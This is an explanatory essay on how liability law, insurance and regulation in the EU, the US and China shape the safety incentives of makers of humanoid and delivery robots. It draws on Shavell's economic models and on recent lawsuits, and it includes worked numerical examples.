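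Fault-based liability and strict liability have different effects when some harm remains after the maker has taken reasonable care. Suppose each robot still causes $30 of expected harm with the safeguard fitted, and a customer values the robot at $20 more than it costs to make. Under a fault-based rule, the maker owes nothing for the remaining harm, so the sale goes ahead and injured people lose more than the buyer and the maker gain. Under strict liability, the price has to cover the $30 as well, so the customer doesn't buy. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the two rules by incentives like these.

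Strict product liability lies between the two. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. This helps people injured by a robot with a learned controller, because they don't have to find a careless decision among years of training runs and updates. They may still struggle to show that the robot's behaviour was a defect.

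### Why a maker may pay for only part of the harm

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that help determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better. Companies often know more about their own risks than officials do, which favours liability. Administrative costs also favour liability, because courts deal only with accidents that have happened, while inspectors must also check careful companies. Regulation has the advantage when companies could not pay for all the harm they cause, or when injured people might not sue.

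A start-up might sell humanoid robots to warehouses. Another company supplies the AI model that controls the robots' arms, and a third installs the robots and connects them to the warehouse's equipment.

Suppose a start-up has $5 million in assets, and each year there is a 1% chance that its robots will injure several people and cause $20 million of harm. The expected harm is $200,000 a year, but the start-up can lose only $5 million, so its own expected loss is $50,000 a year. It would not spend $100,000 a year on a safeguard that removed the risk, although a company with $100 million in assets would.

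Tracing harm to one company is also difficult. If the robot closes its hand on a worker's fingers, the start-up may blame the model, the model's supplier may blame the start-up's additional training, and both may blame the installer for placing the robot too close to the workbench. If the worker can't prove who was responsible, all three may escape liability. Splitting liability equally doesn't necessarily help. In the first example, each company would bear about 27 of the 80, so none would pay 50 for the safeguard alone. They could agree in advance to share its cost, but only if they had foreseen the danger.

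Finally, many injured people don't sue. Someone with a bruised ankle may decide that a lawyer would cost more than the claim is worth, and a worker may not want to upset an employer that likes the robots. A maker could therefore pay little even if its robots caused thousands of minor injuries.

These problems can add up even when each is fairly mild. If injured people can trace 90% of the harm, sue over 80% of what they can trace, and collect 85% of what the courts award, the maker pays for only 61% of the harm. The safeguard, which costs 50, then saves the maker only 49.

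Regulators also make mistakes, because they lack information about individual companies. Shavell (1984) therefore found in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* that combining liability with regulation is generally better than relying on either alone. In the working-paper version of the first article, Shavell (1983) suggested that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment need direct rules. By that reasoning, liability suits a well-funded maker whose robot arms occasionally injure an identifiable worker better than it suits a start-up whose next update could affect a thousand humanoids.

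### The EU's new liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985 and deals with some of these problems. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). Identical robots sold in November and December 2026 may therefore fall under different laws.

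Software now counts as a product, whether it runs inside the robot or on a remote server. The exception is free and open-source software that somebody develops or supplies outside a business. The start-up's model supplier could therefore be liable if a defect in its model made the robot defective. The installer could be liable as a manufacturer if it sold the whole installation under its own name or substantially changed the robot without the start-up's consent.

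If several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them without having to settle each company's share. The company that pays can then try to recover part of it from the others. A wealthy model supplier may also be able to pay when the start-up can't, provided its model was defective.

When the maker is outside the EU, its importer and its authorised representative in the EU are liable too. This could matter a great deal for humanoids, since Chinese companies make almost all of them. An importer that may have to pay for injuries has good reason to ask for the robot's fall test results before placing a large order.

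A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, whether the product can keep learning after it is sold and how other products likely to be used with it could affect it. A humanoid maker that knows its robot will share an aisle with other companies' carts could therefore find it hard to argue that it did not need to account for a cart swerving suddenly. But a robot is not defective merely because a better one exists.

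The directive also makes a defect easier to prove:

- **Disclosure.** Once an injured person has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Impact tests of the kind that Gruendel's complaint attributes to Figure are an obvious example.
- **Presumed defects.** The court presumes a defect if the company withholds that evidence, if the robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such an injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
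- **Technical difficulty.** If the case is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions. For example, if a robot threw a box at someone during normal work, the company might produce logs showing that an intruder had taken control of it. The court would then have to decide whether weak security was itself a defect.

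Under the old law, a maker could often avoid liability by showing that the defect did not exist when it sold the product. It can no longer use that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, as long as these are within its control. A maker that can send updates to its robots therefore can't leave a known fault unfixed and avoid liability because the robots are old. Claims normally expire ten years after sale, or after 25 years if an injury takes a long time to appear.

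Important gaps remain. A maker can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and developers of learned controllers may well try this defence. Only individuals can claim compensation, so a warehouse company whose conveyor is damaged has to rely on its contract or on other law. Countries may set up funds to compensate injured people when the liable company has gone bankrupt, but they don't have to.

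### Uneven national laws

An EU directive generally binds private companies only after each country has written it into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm alert published less than four months before the deadline for doing so, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had shown no public progress.

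Germany has since completed its law, which parliament passed on 8 October and published on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria had consulted on a draft, but by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament. People injured in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on the older rules for a while.

National laws will also differ in places. Finland doesn't accept the defence that science could not have revealed the defect, while Germany does. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumption in complex cases, and courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, Nicolas (2026) expects the first judgments to show when a software fault leads to compensation.

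The European Commission also proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October, while a leading centre-right member said the EU's existing AI law was enough.

### Product law and workers' compensation in the United States

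American product liability is mainly state law. Most states apply strict liability to defective products, but many expect claimants who challenge a robot's design to show that a reasonable safer design was available, which comes close to asking whether the maker was careless. State courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product. But claimants have long been able to demand internal documents before trial, and lawyers often take injury cases for a share of the award, so people with serious injuries can sue without paying in advance.

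An employee injured by a robot at work is usually covered by workers' compensation, which pays for medical care and part of the lost wages, often two-thirds, regardless of who was at fault. In return, the employee generally gives up the right to sue the employer, but can still sue the robot's maker.

| | EU directive | US state product law | US workers' compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays** | Maker, importer or certain others | Usually the maker or seller | Employer or its insurer |
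| **What the injured person must show** | Defect and cause, with some presumptions | Defect and cause | That the injury arose from work |
| **What it covers** | Injury, private property and data | Injury and property, sometimes punitive damages | Medical care and part of lost wages |

Workers' compensation gives employers a reason to keep the robot's workplace safe, since their premiums often rise after accidents. Its effect on robot makers is less predictable. The maker may pay nothing if an injured worker accepts compensation and doesn't sue, unless the employer's insurer seeks to recover the money from the maker. But if the worker sues, the maker may have to pay for an accident that the employer's poor layout helped to cause.

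### A lawsuit over a delivery robot

A woman in Tempe, Arizona, has sued Starship Technologies, alleging that a food delivery robot knocked her down in autumn 2023 while she was working as a parking attendant in an Arizona State University garage (KYMA, *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries*, 2026). She alleges that it backed into her unexpectedly and caused "severe and permanent injuries" (Weiss, *Delivery robot disaster*, 2026). No court had ruled on her claims when the suit became news in July 2026.

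If her account is right, she was at work and had no part in ordering the robot. Workers' compensation might have covered some of her losses, but only a claim against Starship, the robot's maker, could make the company pay. The news came more than two and a half years after the alleged accident. A maker that updates its robots every month would have released about 30 versions in that time. The threat of a lawsuit therefore has to influence engineers long before any judgment.

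*Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) mentions a New Jersey cyclist who says that a robot hit him and that he plans to sue both Uber and an autonomous vehicle company.

The collision in Estonia mentioned earlier, in which up to nine bus passengers were hurt, also shows why evidence matters. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* reports that a robot Starship operated for the delivery company Bolt entered a crossing in Tallinn on a red light on 26 October 2026. Starship blamed the misread signal on night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the position of the traffic lights. The bus company alleged that the robot left before the police arrived, while Starship said its data showed the robot waiting beside the road for several minutes. An injured passenger could hardly settle that dispute without Starship's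 records.

Many cases end without a judgment. Tesla, for example, settled a case over a 2023 death in Arizona (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). A settlement can compensate a family years sooner than a trial, but it leaves other makers without a ruling on whether the software was defective.

### What an insurer can add

Insurance can weaken the incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for accidents. It can also strengthen that incentive if the premium depends on how safe the robot is.

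Suppose the humanoid start-up has to insure itself for the full $20 million. At a 1% annual risk, the cover would cost $200,000 a year, before the insurer's own costs. If the insurer waives that charge for companies with the $100,000 safeguard, the start-up saves $100,000 overall by fitting it. Without insurance, it would have left the safeguard out. But if the insurer can't tell which companies have the safeguard, it has to charge them all the same premium, and no company saves money by fitting it.

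Insurers inspect what they cover. Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in 1866, sent engineers to look for cracks in its customers' boilers. A robot insurer could watch stop tests, read incident logs and check the layout of a warehouse. It could also require, for example, that the operator install safety updates within a week, and have the customer pay the first part of each claim.

To set a price, an insurer needs to know how often robots hurt people. With 43 claims, it could estimate the rate to within about 25%, with 90% confidence. If a humanoid caused one claim per million hours of operation, 800 of them working sixteen hours a day would take more than nine years to produce 43 claims, and by then the earliest claims would involve robots no longer sold. The insurer could pool several makers' records, but it would have to assume that their robots were similar.

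Insurers have better claims records for driverless cars than for humanoid robots. In 2024 the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared claims over 25.3 million miles of driverless travel with those for human drivers. They found two injury claims against Waymo, where human drivers would have had about 26. Two claims is a small sample, but the figure for human drivers came from hundreds of thousands of claims, and insurers of humanoid robots have no comparable baseline.

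Shared software also makes robots harder to insure, because one flaw can affect them all. If each of 1,000 robots has an independent 1% chance of causing a $100,000 claim in a year, the insurer expects to pay $1 million and will rarely pay more than $2 million. If there is instead a 1% chance that a flawed update makes every robot cause a claim, the expected cost is still $1 million, but the insurer could owe $100 million at once. It would have to hold much more money in reserve, charge extra or refuse cover.

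### The cover available in 2025 and 2026

Makers and operators can buy ordinary liability policies, and some governments require them. California requires companies testing driverless cars to show that they can pay at least $5 million in damages. Florida requires the owner of a delivery robot to carry at least $100,000 of insurance, but a claim for one badly broken leg could use all of it. Chinese insurers began selling policies specifically for humanoid robots in 2025, covering damage to the robot and injuries to other people.

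Some insurers have become more cautious about AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The exact wording may determine whether they apply to a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model. A maker that assumes its general policy covers such a robot could learn after an accident that it does not.

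Older insurance policies may also not fully cover liability under the new EU rules. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht: Makler müssen jetzt handeln* (2026) urges German insurance brokers to check their business customers' cover. *Product liability extended*, from the German chambers of commerce (DIHK), notes that the law also removes liability caps. Germany had capped a maker's liability for injuries from the same defect at €85 million, so one flaw in a large fleet could now cost its maker more than that. The Commission must report on the availability of product liability insurance by December 2030.

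### A proposal for makers to insure one another

Robot makers could set up a mutual insurer, owned by the companies it covers. No such insurer is known to cover humanoid makers, but shipowners have used mutual insurance for more than a century. Their clubs insure most of the world's ocean-going ships, inspect vessels and can ask members for more money after a bad year. Shipowners compete for the same cargo, so they are a closer model for robot makers than the nuclear companies were.

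Suppose ten makers, including the start-up, agree to share every claim equally. A $20 million accident would then cost each of them $2 million. If the risk of such an accident is 1% a year, the start-up's expected share is only $20,000 a year, while the other nine together bear $180,000. Those nine would gain by making the $100,000 safeguard a condition of membership, even if they paid for it themselves.

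The mutual would need the power to inspect members and expel careless ones, or it would attract the companies most likely to have accidents. It would also have to stop established makers from using its conditions to keep newcomers out. If all ten used the same faulty software, they could all have accidents in the same month, and none could afford to help the others. The mutual would need outside reinsurance for that case, and the reinsurer would want the same accident records that insurers lack now.

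## Regulation in the European Union, the United States and China

A government can stop a careless company from selling robots, which a mutual insurer can't do by refusing coverage. Laws also bind companies that would never sign a pledge or apply for a certificate, and those companies' robots may most need checking.

### How large a penalty has to be

In the two-maker game, a company gained 2 by launching its robot before testing it fully. If a government fines companies that do this but inspectors catch only one offender in four, the expected penalty is a quarter of the fine, so the fine has to be more than 8 to deter the company. If inspectors caught half of all offenders, any fine above 4 would be enough.

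Large fines are cheaper than extra inspectors, but they don't deter a company that couldn't pay them. A start-up with assets of 5 can lose at most 5, however large the fine. If inspectors catch one offender in four, launching early costs the start-up 1.25 on average in fines, so it would still gain by doing so. Inspectors would have to catch more than 40% of offenders to change its decision.

Governments can also order a company to stop selling. If the start-up expects to earn 12 from its robot over the next few years, a one-in-four chance of losing those earnings is an expected loss of 3, which is enough to deter it. Losing its California permit hurt Cruise far more than its fines did.

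### The EU's Machinery Regulation

The main EU law on robot safety is the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the Machinery Directive. Le Fil Robotique notes that recent delays to the EU's AI rules have not changed this date. Unlike the Product Liability Directive, the regulation takes effect throughout the EU without national laws to implement it.

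A maker may sell a machine only if it meets the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III of the regulation. These mostly describe results rather than designs. For example, a machine must be stable enough not to fall over, and a power failure must not make it dangerous. A fixed arm can meet these two requirements with bolts and brakes, but they will be hard to meet for a walking humanoid that collapses when its battery fails.

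The annex also has new requirements for machines that learn. Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and space of movement, and record data about safety-related decisions. Makers also have to consider the psychological stress people may feel when sharing a space with a machine.

Before selling a robot in the European Union, the maker must compile a technical file, complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. It must keep the file for at least ten years and give authorities the source code if they need it to check compliance. If the maker later has reason to believe that the robot doesn't comply, it must immediately fix, withdraw or recall the robot. It must also inform the authorities if the robot is dangerous.

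The preamble to the signed text, the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), explains how these duties apply to some of the problems that robots raise:

- **Imports.** A foreign company can sell in the EU only if somebody established there takes responsibility for the product.
- **Updates.** The risk assessment should cover software updates that the maker already foresees. Under the regulation's definition, a change that the maker planned does not count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new conformity assessment.
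- **Other machines.** Makers must assess how their machine interacts with others in a coordinated system. This would include carts that a warehouse installs as part of one system with a humanoid, but probably not a rival's cart that the warehouse buys two years later.

The regulation excludes cars, which have their own approval laws, and household appliances covered by the EU's laws on electrical and radio equipment. These appliances include robot vacuum cleaners, and might include home humanoids if the authorities decide that a robot that washes dishes is a household appliance. The electrical and radio equipment laws also require products to be safe, but in more general terms.

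The Machinery Regulation covers road vehicles that have no approval law of their own, except for risks from driving on public roads. It would therefore probably cover the risk of a pavement delivery robot's lid crushing a customer's fingers, but not the risk of the robot entering a crossing on a red light, as a Starship robot reportedly did in Tallinn.

### Which learned software needs an outside assessor

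Makers can assess most machines themselves, according to *The new Machinery Regulation is published* by the farm machinery association CEMA. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that a third party, called a notified body, must always assess. Four are conventional products, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in.

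The requirement therefore depends on what the learned software does. If a learned controller only decides how to pick up a bin, and a separate rule-based system can stop the robot, the controller doesn't ensure a safety function. A learned person detector that triggers the protective stop does ensure one, because the stop won't begin if the detector misses somebody. Digit 5 uses AI to detect people, so Agility may need a notified body to assess that part of the robot if it sells Digit 5 in the EU.

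The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear. Many makers train a model, freeze it and install the same version in every robot. On a narrow reading, such a model doesn't evolve, so the maker could assess it without a third party. The testing company Intertek (2025) prefers a broader reading, which covers models that learned before the sale as well as those that keep learning afterwards. Intertek sells assessments, so it gains from the broader reading, but that reading also makes more sense for safety. A frozen detector can fail to recognise a crouching person just as a changing one can, and nobody can check either rule by rule.

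Walking does not in itself mean that a humanoid must be assessed by a notified body. The Commission can add a type of machine to the list of those that must be if the type presents a serious potential risk and meets one of several further conditions, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess its risks. Humanoids seem to meet both of those conditions. However, the Commission must also consider accident data for at least the preceding four years, and most humanoids are too new to have any. Member states report these data only every five years, and their first reports were due in July 2025. A member state that is worried about humanoids does not have to wait for the next reports in 2030, because the Commission must carry out an assessment as soon as any member state raises a concern.

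### What a maker does when there is no harmonised standard

No harmonised standard yet fully covers the safety of walking humanoids, according to Le Fil Robotique, so their makers can't rely on the presumption of conformity that such a standard gives. They can still sell the robots legally, but they have to show compliance in another way.

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), makers in this position must base their risk assessment on current technical standards, and should also consider the latest science and technology to avoid liability. A humanoid maker might use ISO 12100 to list the hazards and ISO 13849 to calculate the reliability of the sensors and switches. It could take its stop tests from the draft of ISO 25785-1. If no standard or draft covers a hazard, the maker has to devise its own test and explain in the technical file why the result is good enough. It can also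 pay an independent laboratory to check this reasoning, but it doesn't have to.

To meet the requirement on power failure, one maker could fit a reserve battery, disconnect the main one 3,000 times while the robot walks, and record whether it reaches a crouch each time. A rival could run the same test 20 times on a dry floor and sign the same declaration. Both robots would carry the same CE mark, and buyers would normally be unable to see the difference because makers keep their technical files private. An inspector could challenge the second maker, but would first have to select its robot from thousands of other machines and then argue about how much testing was enough. The law is binding, but without a standard its requirements are too vague to stop a determined maker from doing too little to meet them.

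### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, originally placed its own duties on high-risk AI in machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed this in July 2026 to avoid overlapping rules. Only a few articles of the AI Act still apply directly to high-risk AI in machines. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028, a year later than the AI Act's original date for such products.

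The Commission has to reflect AI Act requirements, including those on risk management, suitable training data, human oversight, accuracy and protection against attacks. Makers will also have to monitor their AI systems after sale and report serious incidents. This could give the EU its first systematic records of injuries caused by learned safety systems in robots.

These duties may apply to few robots. Under the AI Act's 2024 text, AI in a product is high-risk only if another EU law already requires a third party to assess that product. For machinery, that depends on how the phrase "self-evolving" is read. On the narrow reading, a humanoid whose person detector no longer learns could avoid both assessment by a notified body and the requirements for high-risk AI.

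The AI Act also makes an exception for existing products. If a maker lawfully sells even one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This spares makers from redesigning old products but gives them a reason to launch just before the deadline. The exception would help humanoid makers less than most other makers, because retraining a controller could count as a significant change. The Commission has not yet decided whether the new machinery requirements will include a similar exception.

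### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most products that can connect to a network or another device, including robots but not cars. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Makers will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws and supply security updates for at least five years, unless the product is normally used for less time. They must also list the main software components in each product, which should help a maker discover if its two detection systems rely on the same library.

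One duty has applied since 11 September 2026. A maker that learns of an attack exploiting a flaw in its product must give the authorities a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

This law fits the interdependent security problem well because it requires every maker whose robots share a network to protect those robots. If the authorities enforce it, each maker can expect the others to comply.

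### Three US agencies and the gap between them

The United States has no general law that requires a maker to show that a robot is safe before selling it. Three federal agencies have powers over different robots:

| Agency | Whom it can act against | Main powers | Gap for humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA | Employers | Inspections, fines | Cannot order a maker to recall a robot |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) | Makers, importers and sellers of consumer products | Recalls, fines, mandatory standards | Does not cover robots made only for workplaces |
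| NHTSA | Makers of road vehicles and their parts | Standards, recalls, crash reporting | Does not cover robots that are not road vehicles |

US employers must keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to kill or seriously injure workers. OSHA has no specific standard for robots, so its inspectors rely on this general duty and on rules about machine guards and cutting the power during repairs. In 2025 the maximum fine was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. If fencing off a robot costs $50,000 and inspectors would catch one unfenced robot in ten, the expected fine for a serious violation is only $1,655. Insurance premiums and the fear of an accident probably do more to persuade the employer to install the fence.

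If one of Agility's Digit robots fell on a warehouse worker, OSHA could fine the warehouse company for letting people walk too close, but it couldn't order Agility to correct the same fault in every other Digit. Employers must report deaths to OSHA within eight hours, and amputations and hospital admissions within 24, but these reports don't have to go to the robot's maker.

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates home humanoids. A company that learns of a defect that could seriously injure people must tell the agency within 24 hours, and the agency can seek a recall. But the agency has no mandatory standard for humanoids, and by law it must rely on a voluntary standard instead of a mandatory one if the voluntary standard would reduce the risk enough and most makers would follow it. Federal law restricts what the agency can publish from companies' reports,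 so a family choosing a robot may never learn about a reported defect.

Regulators watch cars much more closely. Manufacturers certify that their own new models meet federal standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a dangerous defect. A software recall for driverless cars can reach the whole fleet within days. Pavement delivery robots fall mostly under state and city rules.

Humanoid makers do not generally want a stricter federal system. In a video, Agility's chief executive recommended voluntary standards and safety frameworks led by the industry, according to Le Fil Robotique. The company's chairman told the US Senate that "safety often lags behind technical ability" and that the industry owed the public a safety argument backed by data (Shelton, 2026, *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness*). He thought the best way to build that argument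 was to gain experience in controlled workplaces first. Starting there is sensible, but no federal law requires Agility's competitors to do so.

### What crash reports have and have not revealed

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving driverless cars and certain driver-assistance systems. They had one day to report the most serious crashes, until NHTSA extended the deadline to five days in 2025.

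The reports have helped to expose faults that several cars share, which investigators could hardly identify from a single minor collision. In December 2023, two Waymos hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other while a tow truck was pulling it along at an angle. Both had made the same mistake about where the pickup would go, and Waymo recalled its software. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation after 22 reports of Waymos hitting objects such as gates and chains or apparently breaking traffic rules. A year later, Waymo recalled 1,212 cars.

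The reports are much worse for comparing companies, because the order doesn't require companies to say how far their cars have driven. Suppose one company reports 30 crashes and another reports 10. If the first company's cars drove 30 million miles and the second's drove 2 million, the second's crashed five times as often per mile. NHTSA's first release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving driver assistance, and 273 of them involved Teslas. But Tesla had far more cars with driver assistance on the road than most rivals. Its cars also send crash data back automatically, so it heard about crashes that other makers may have missed.

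Crash reports also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses without crashing, and the problem became known through a video and complaints from a school district. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep parts of a report confidential, and Tesla has often had its description of the crash removed from the public version. The reports don't establish who was at fault.

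Finally, the system depends on honest reports. Cruise's report left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and investigators could prove the omission because there was a video. A humanoid may also record an accident, but the maker or the warehouse usually controls the recording.

A reporting rule for humanoids could avoid some of these weaknesses if it required the common incident record described earlier, which includes hours worked and harmless falls. If 800 robots each worked sixteen hours a day and fell once every 1,000 hours, there would be about 13 reports a day. That number is manageable, and the reports would show much sooner than injury reports whether an update had made falls more common.

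### The July 2026 measure against foreign-made robots

The strictest federal measure on humanoids came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises equipment that emits radio signals. Under a 2019 law on secure communications networks, the FCC keeps a list of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security or to the safety of Americans. On 27 July 2026, a group of government agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC a determination on robots. The next day, the FCC issued *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), concluding that the law required it to add the robots to the list once it had received the determination.

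New models on the list can't get the authorisation they need for sale in the United States. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), people can keep using robots they already own, and companies can keep selling models the FCC has approved. A maker can ask the Department of War for an exemption.

The measure covers far more than humanoids. Tom's Hardware's *FCC robot ban covers any ground robot over 4.4 pounds* describes a test that many robot vacuum cleaners would meet, based on weight, sensors, software and a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second. Warehouse carts may count even if they follow fixed paths, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*. The definition excludes fixed industrial arms, drones and medical robots, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and connected vehicles, according to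 Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*.

The rule applies to every foreign country, though ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) describes China as the main target. It could also affect American companies. LexBlog (2026) explains that a robot counts as foreign-produced unless it meets the government's "Buy American" test, which covers both where the parts come from and where the robot is made. Domestic parts generally have to make up at least 65% of the cost of all parts, rising to 75% in 2029, so an American humanoid with imported motors, magnets and batteries might fail.

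The government's stated reasons are dependence on foreign suppliers and the risk that someone could spy on Americans through the robots or control the robots remotely. The concerns about spying and remote control have some basis. Shelton told the Senate that security researchers had found a flaw in a Chinese humanoid that allowed remote takeover, and that the robot continuously sent data to a remote server. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) mentions a case of remote access to thousands of home robots.

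The measure may prevent some injuries, since a hijacked robot could hurt somebody. But the notice sets no requirements for falls, contact forces or protective stops. Whether a humanoid needs an exemption depends on where companies build it, so a foreign one would need an exemption even if it passed every stop test. An American robot that often fell over would not, and one with the same security flaw as a foreign robot could stay on sale.

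The measure may also change competition. Policy Gradients' *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots*, which supports the measure, says its main purpose is national security but that it also creates a protected market for American makers. If cheap Chinese rivals can't bring new models to the United States, those makers may feel less pressure to rush, but also less pressure to improve. They still have to compete with one another.

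### What is binding in China

China plans at least 100 standards for humanoid robots, but a standard does not automatically create a legal duty. Under China's Standardization Law, a national standard with the code GB is mandatory, and nobody may make, import or sell a product that fails to meet it. A standard with the code GB/T is a recommendation unless a law or contract refers to it. Most robot standards have been recommendations.

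Robot makers still have binding duties under more general laws. The Product Quality Law requires industrial products that could endanger people to meet the relevant safety standards or, where none exist, still to be safe. Where no standards exist, inspectors have no agreed test to apply, which is also a weakness of the EU's position on humanoids. A company must tell the provincial market regulator within two working days if it finds that a consumer product has caused or could cause death or serious injury, and the regulator can order a recall. Makers of network products must report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days. Employers also have duties under the Work Safety Law.

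China also requires certification for products in a catalogue that includes cars and many household appliances. As of 2025 the catalogue had no category for humanoids, and the main certification scheme for robots was voluntary.

In China, too, cars face stricter rules than humanoids. In 2025, the country's industry ministry and market regulator tightened their control of driver-assistance software, and carmakers must now file information about an update with the authorities before sending it to cars. Humanoid makers have no equivalent duty when they retrain their robots' walking software. If China extended the rule to humanoids, it would apply to the companies that shipped 97% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, at least for the robots they sell in China.

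### Whether makers will choose the laxest country

Companies sometimes move to avoid rules. In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required. When the state cancelled the cars' registrations, Uber moved them to Arizona, where the rules were looser and the governor welcomed them. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and the governor suspended the tests.

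Moving abroad to avoid safety rules works less well for robots on sale, because product rules usually depend on where a company sells a robot, not where it builds it. A maker that moved its factory to a country without safety rules would still have to comply with the Machinery Regulation to sell in Germany. EU rules can also affect products sold elsewhere, because companies that need the EU market design their products to meet its rules and find it too expensive to make a second version for other countries. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect".

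Suppose the EU's requirements add $2,000 to the cost of a humanoid, and developing a second, cheaper version for other countries would cost $30 million. The maker would have to sell more than 15,000 of the cheaper humanoids to save money. Unitree shipped just over 5,500 humanoids in 2025, so at these costs selling one version everywhere would have been cheaper. If sales grow as fast as forecasters expect, several makers will soon pass 15,000.

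The effect also depends on what the rule requires. Stronger brakes or a reserve battery are part of the hardware, so making a version without them for other markets requires new designs and tests. A speed limit near people is often set in software, and a maker can raise it for another country at almost no cost. EU rules are therefore more likely to spread safer hardware than cautious settings.

Enforcement may vary even within the EU, because each country sets its own fines and employs its own inspectors. Countries generally have to admit robots that comply with the regulation. A maker could sell first in a country with few inspectors and gain a reputation there before anyone examined its technical file. Authorities elsewhere could still act once the robot reached their markets.

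A large market gives makers a reason to follow stricter rules only if compliance gives them access to it. The EU gives access to any maker that meets its requirements. The American measure offers foreign makers an exemption on national security grounds, so it gives them little reason to reduce falls or painful collisions. Unitree's shares rose sharply three weeks after the measure, which suggests that its investors did not consider new US sales essential.

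### Small firms, incumbents and slow rules

Regulation can be harder on small makers because many of its costs do not depend on sales. If an outside assessment costs $100,000, it adds $2,000 to each robot for a company that sells 50, but only $20 for one that sells 5,000. The European Union estimates that about 98% of machinery companies are small or medium-sized, and it asks notified bodies to consider lower fees for them. Governments could also pay for shared test sites. They have less reason to lower safety requirements for small companies, whose humanoids can injure people just as badly if they fall.

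Established makers may lobby regulators, as they might a standards committee, for rules that keep rivals out or limit imports. This is a strong objection to rules based on a product's origin, because a foreign maker cannot satisfy them by making its robot safer. It is a weaker objection to a published test that any maker can take. A test of how well a robot stops on a wet floor could help a newcomer, because a good result would count for more than a well-known brand. But the test will still protect established makers if only two laboratories can run it and both have a year's waiting list.

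Rules also lag behind technology, for example in the EU. The Machinery Regulation dates from 2023, but ISO does not expect to finish its standard for balancing robots until about 2028. The AI requirements for machines were postponed to August 2028 at the latest, partly because standards bodies and national authorities were not ready for the original dates. By then, makers may have sold several generations of humanoids.

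The EU reduces this lag by putting broad requirements in the law and leaving the details to standards, which committees can revise more quickly. The old directive already required that a power failure not make a machine dangerous, years before anyone sold a humanoid, and that requirement covers humanoids without amendment. The Commission can also require outside assessment for another type of machine by adding it to a list, without a new law. Governments could shorten the lag further by requiring every maker to put its robots through a provisional test, such as the stop test suggested earlier, and publish the result.
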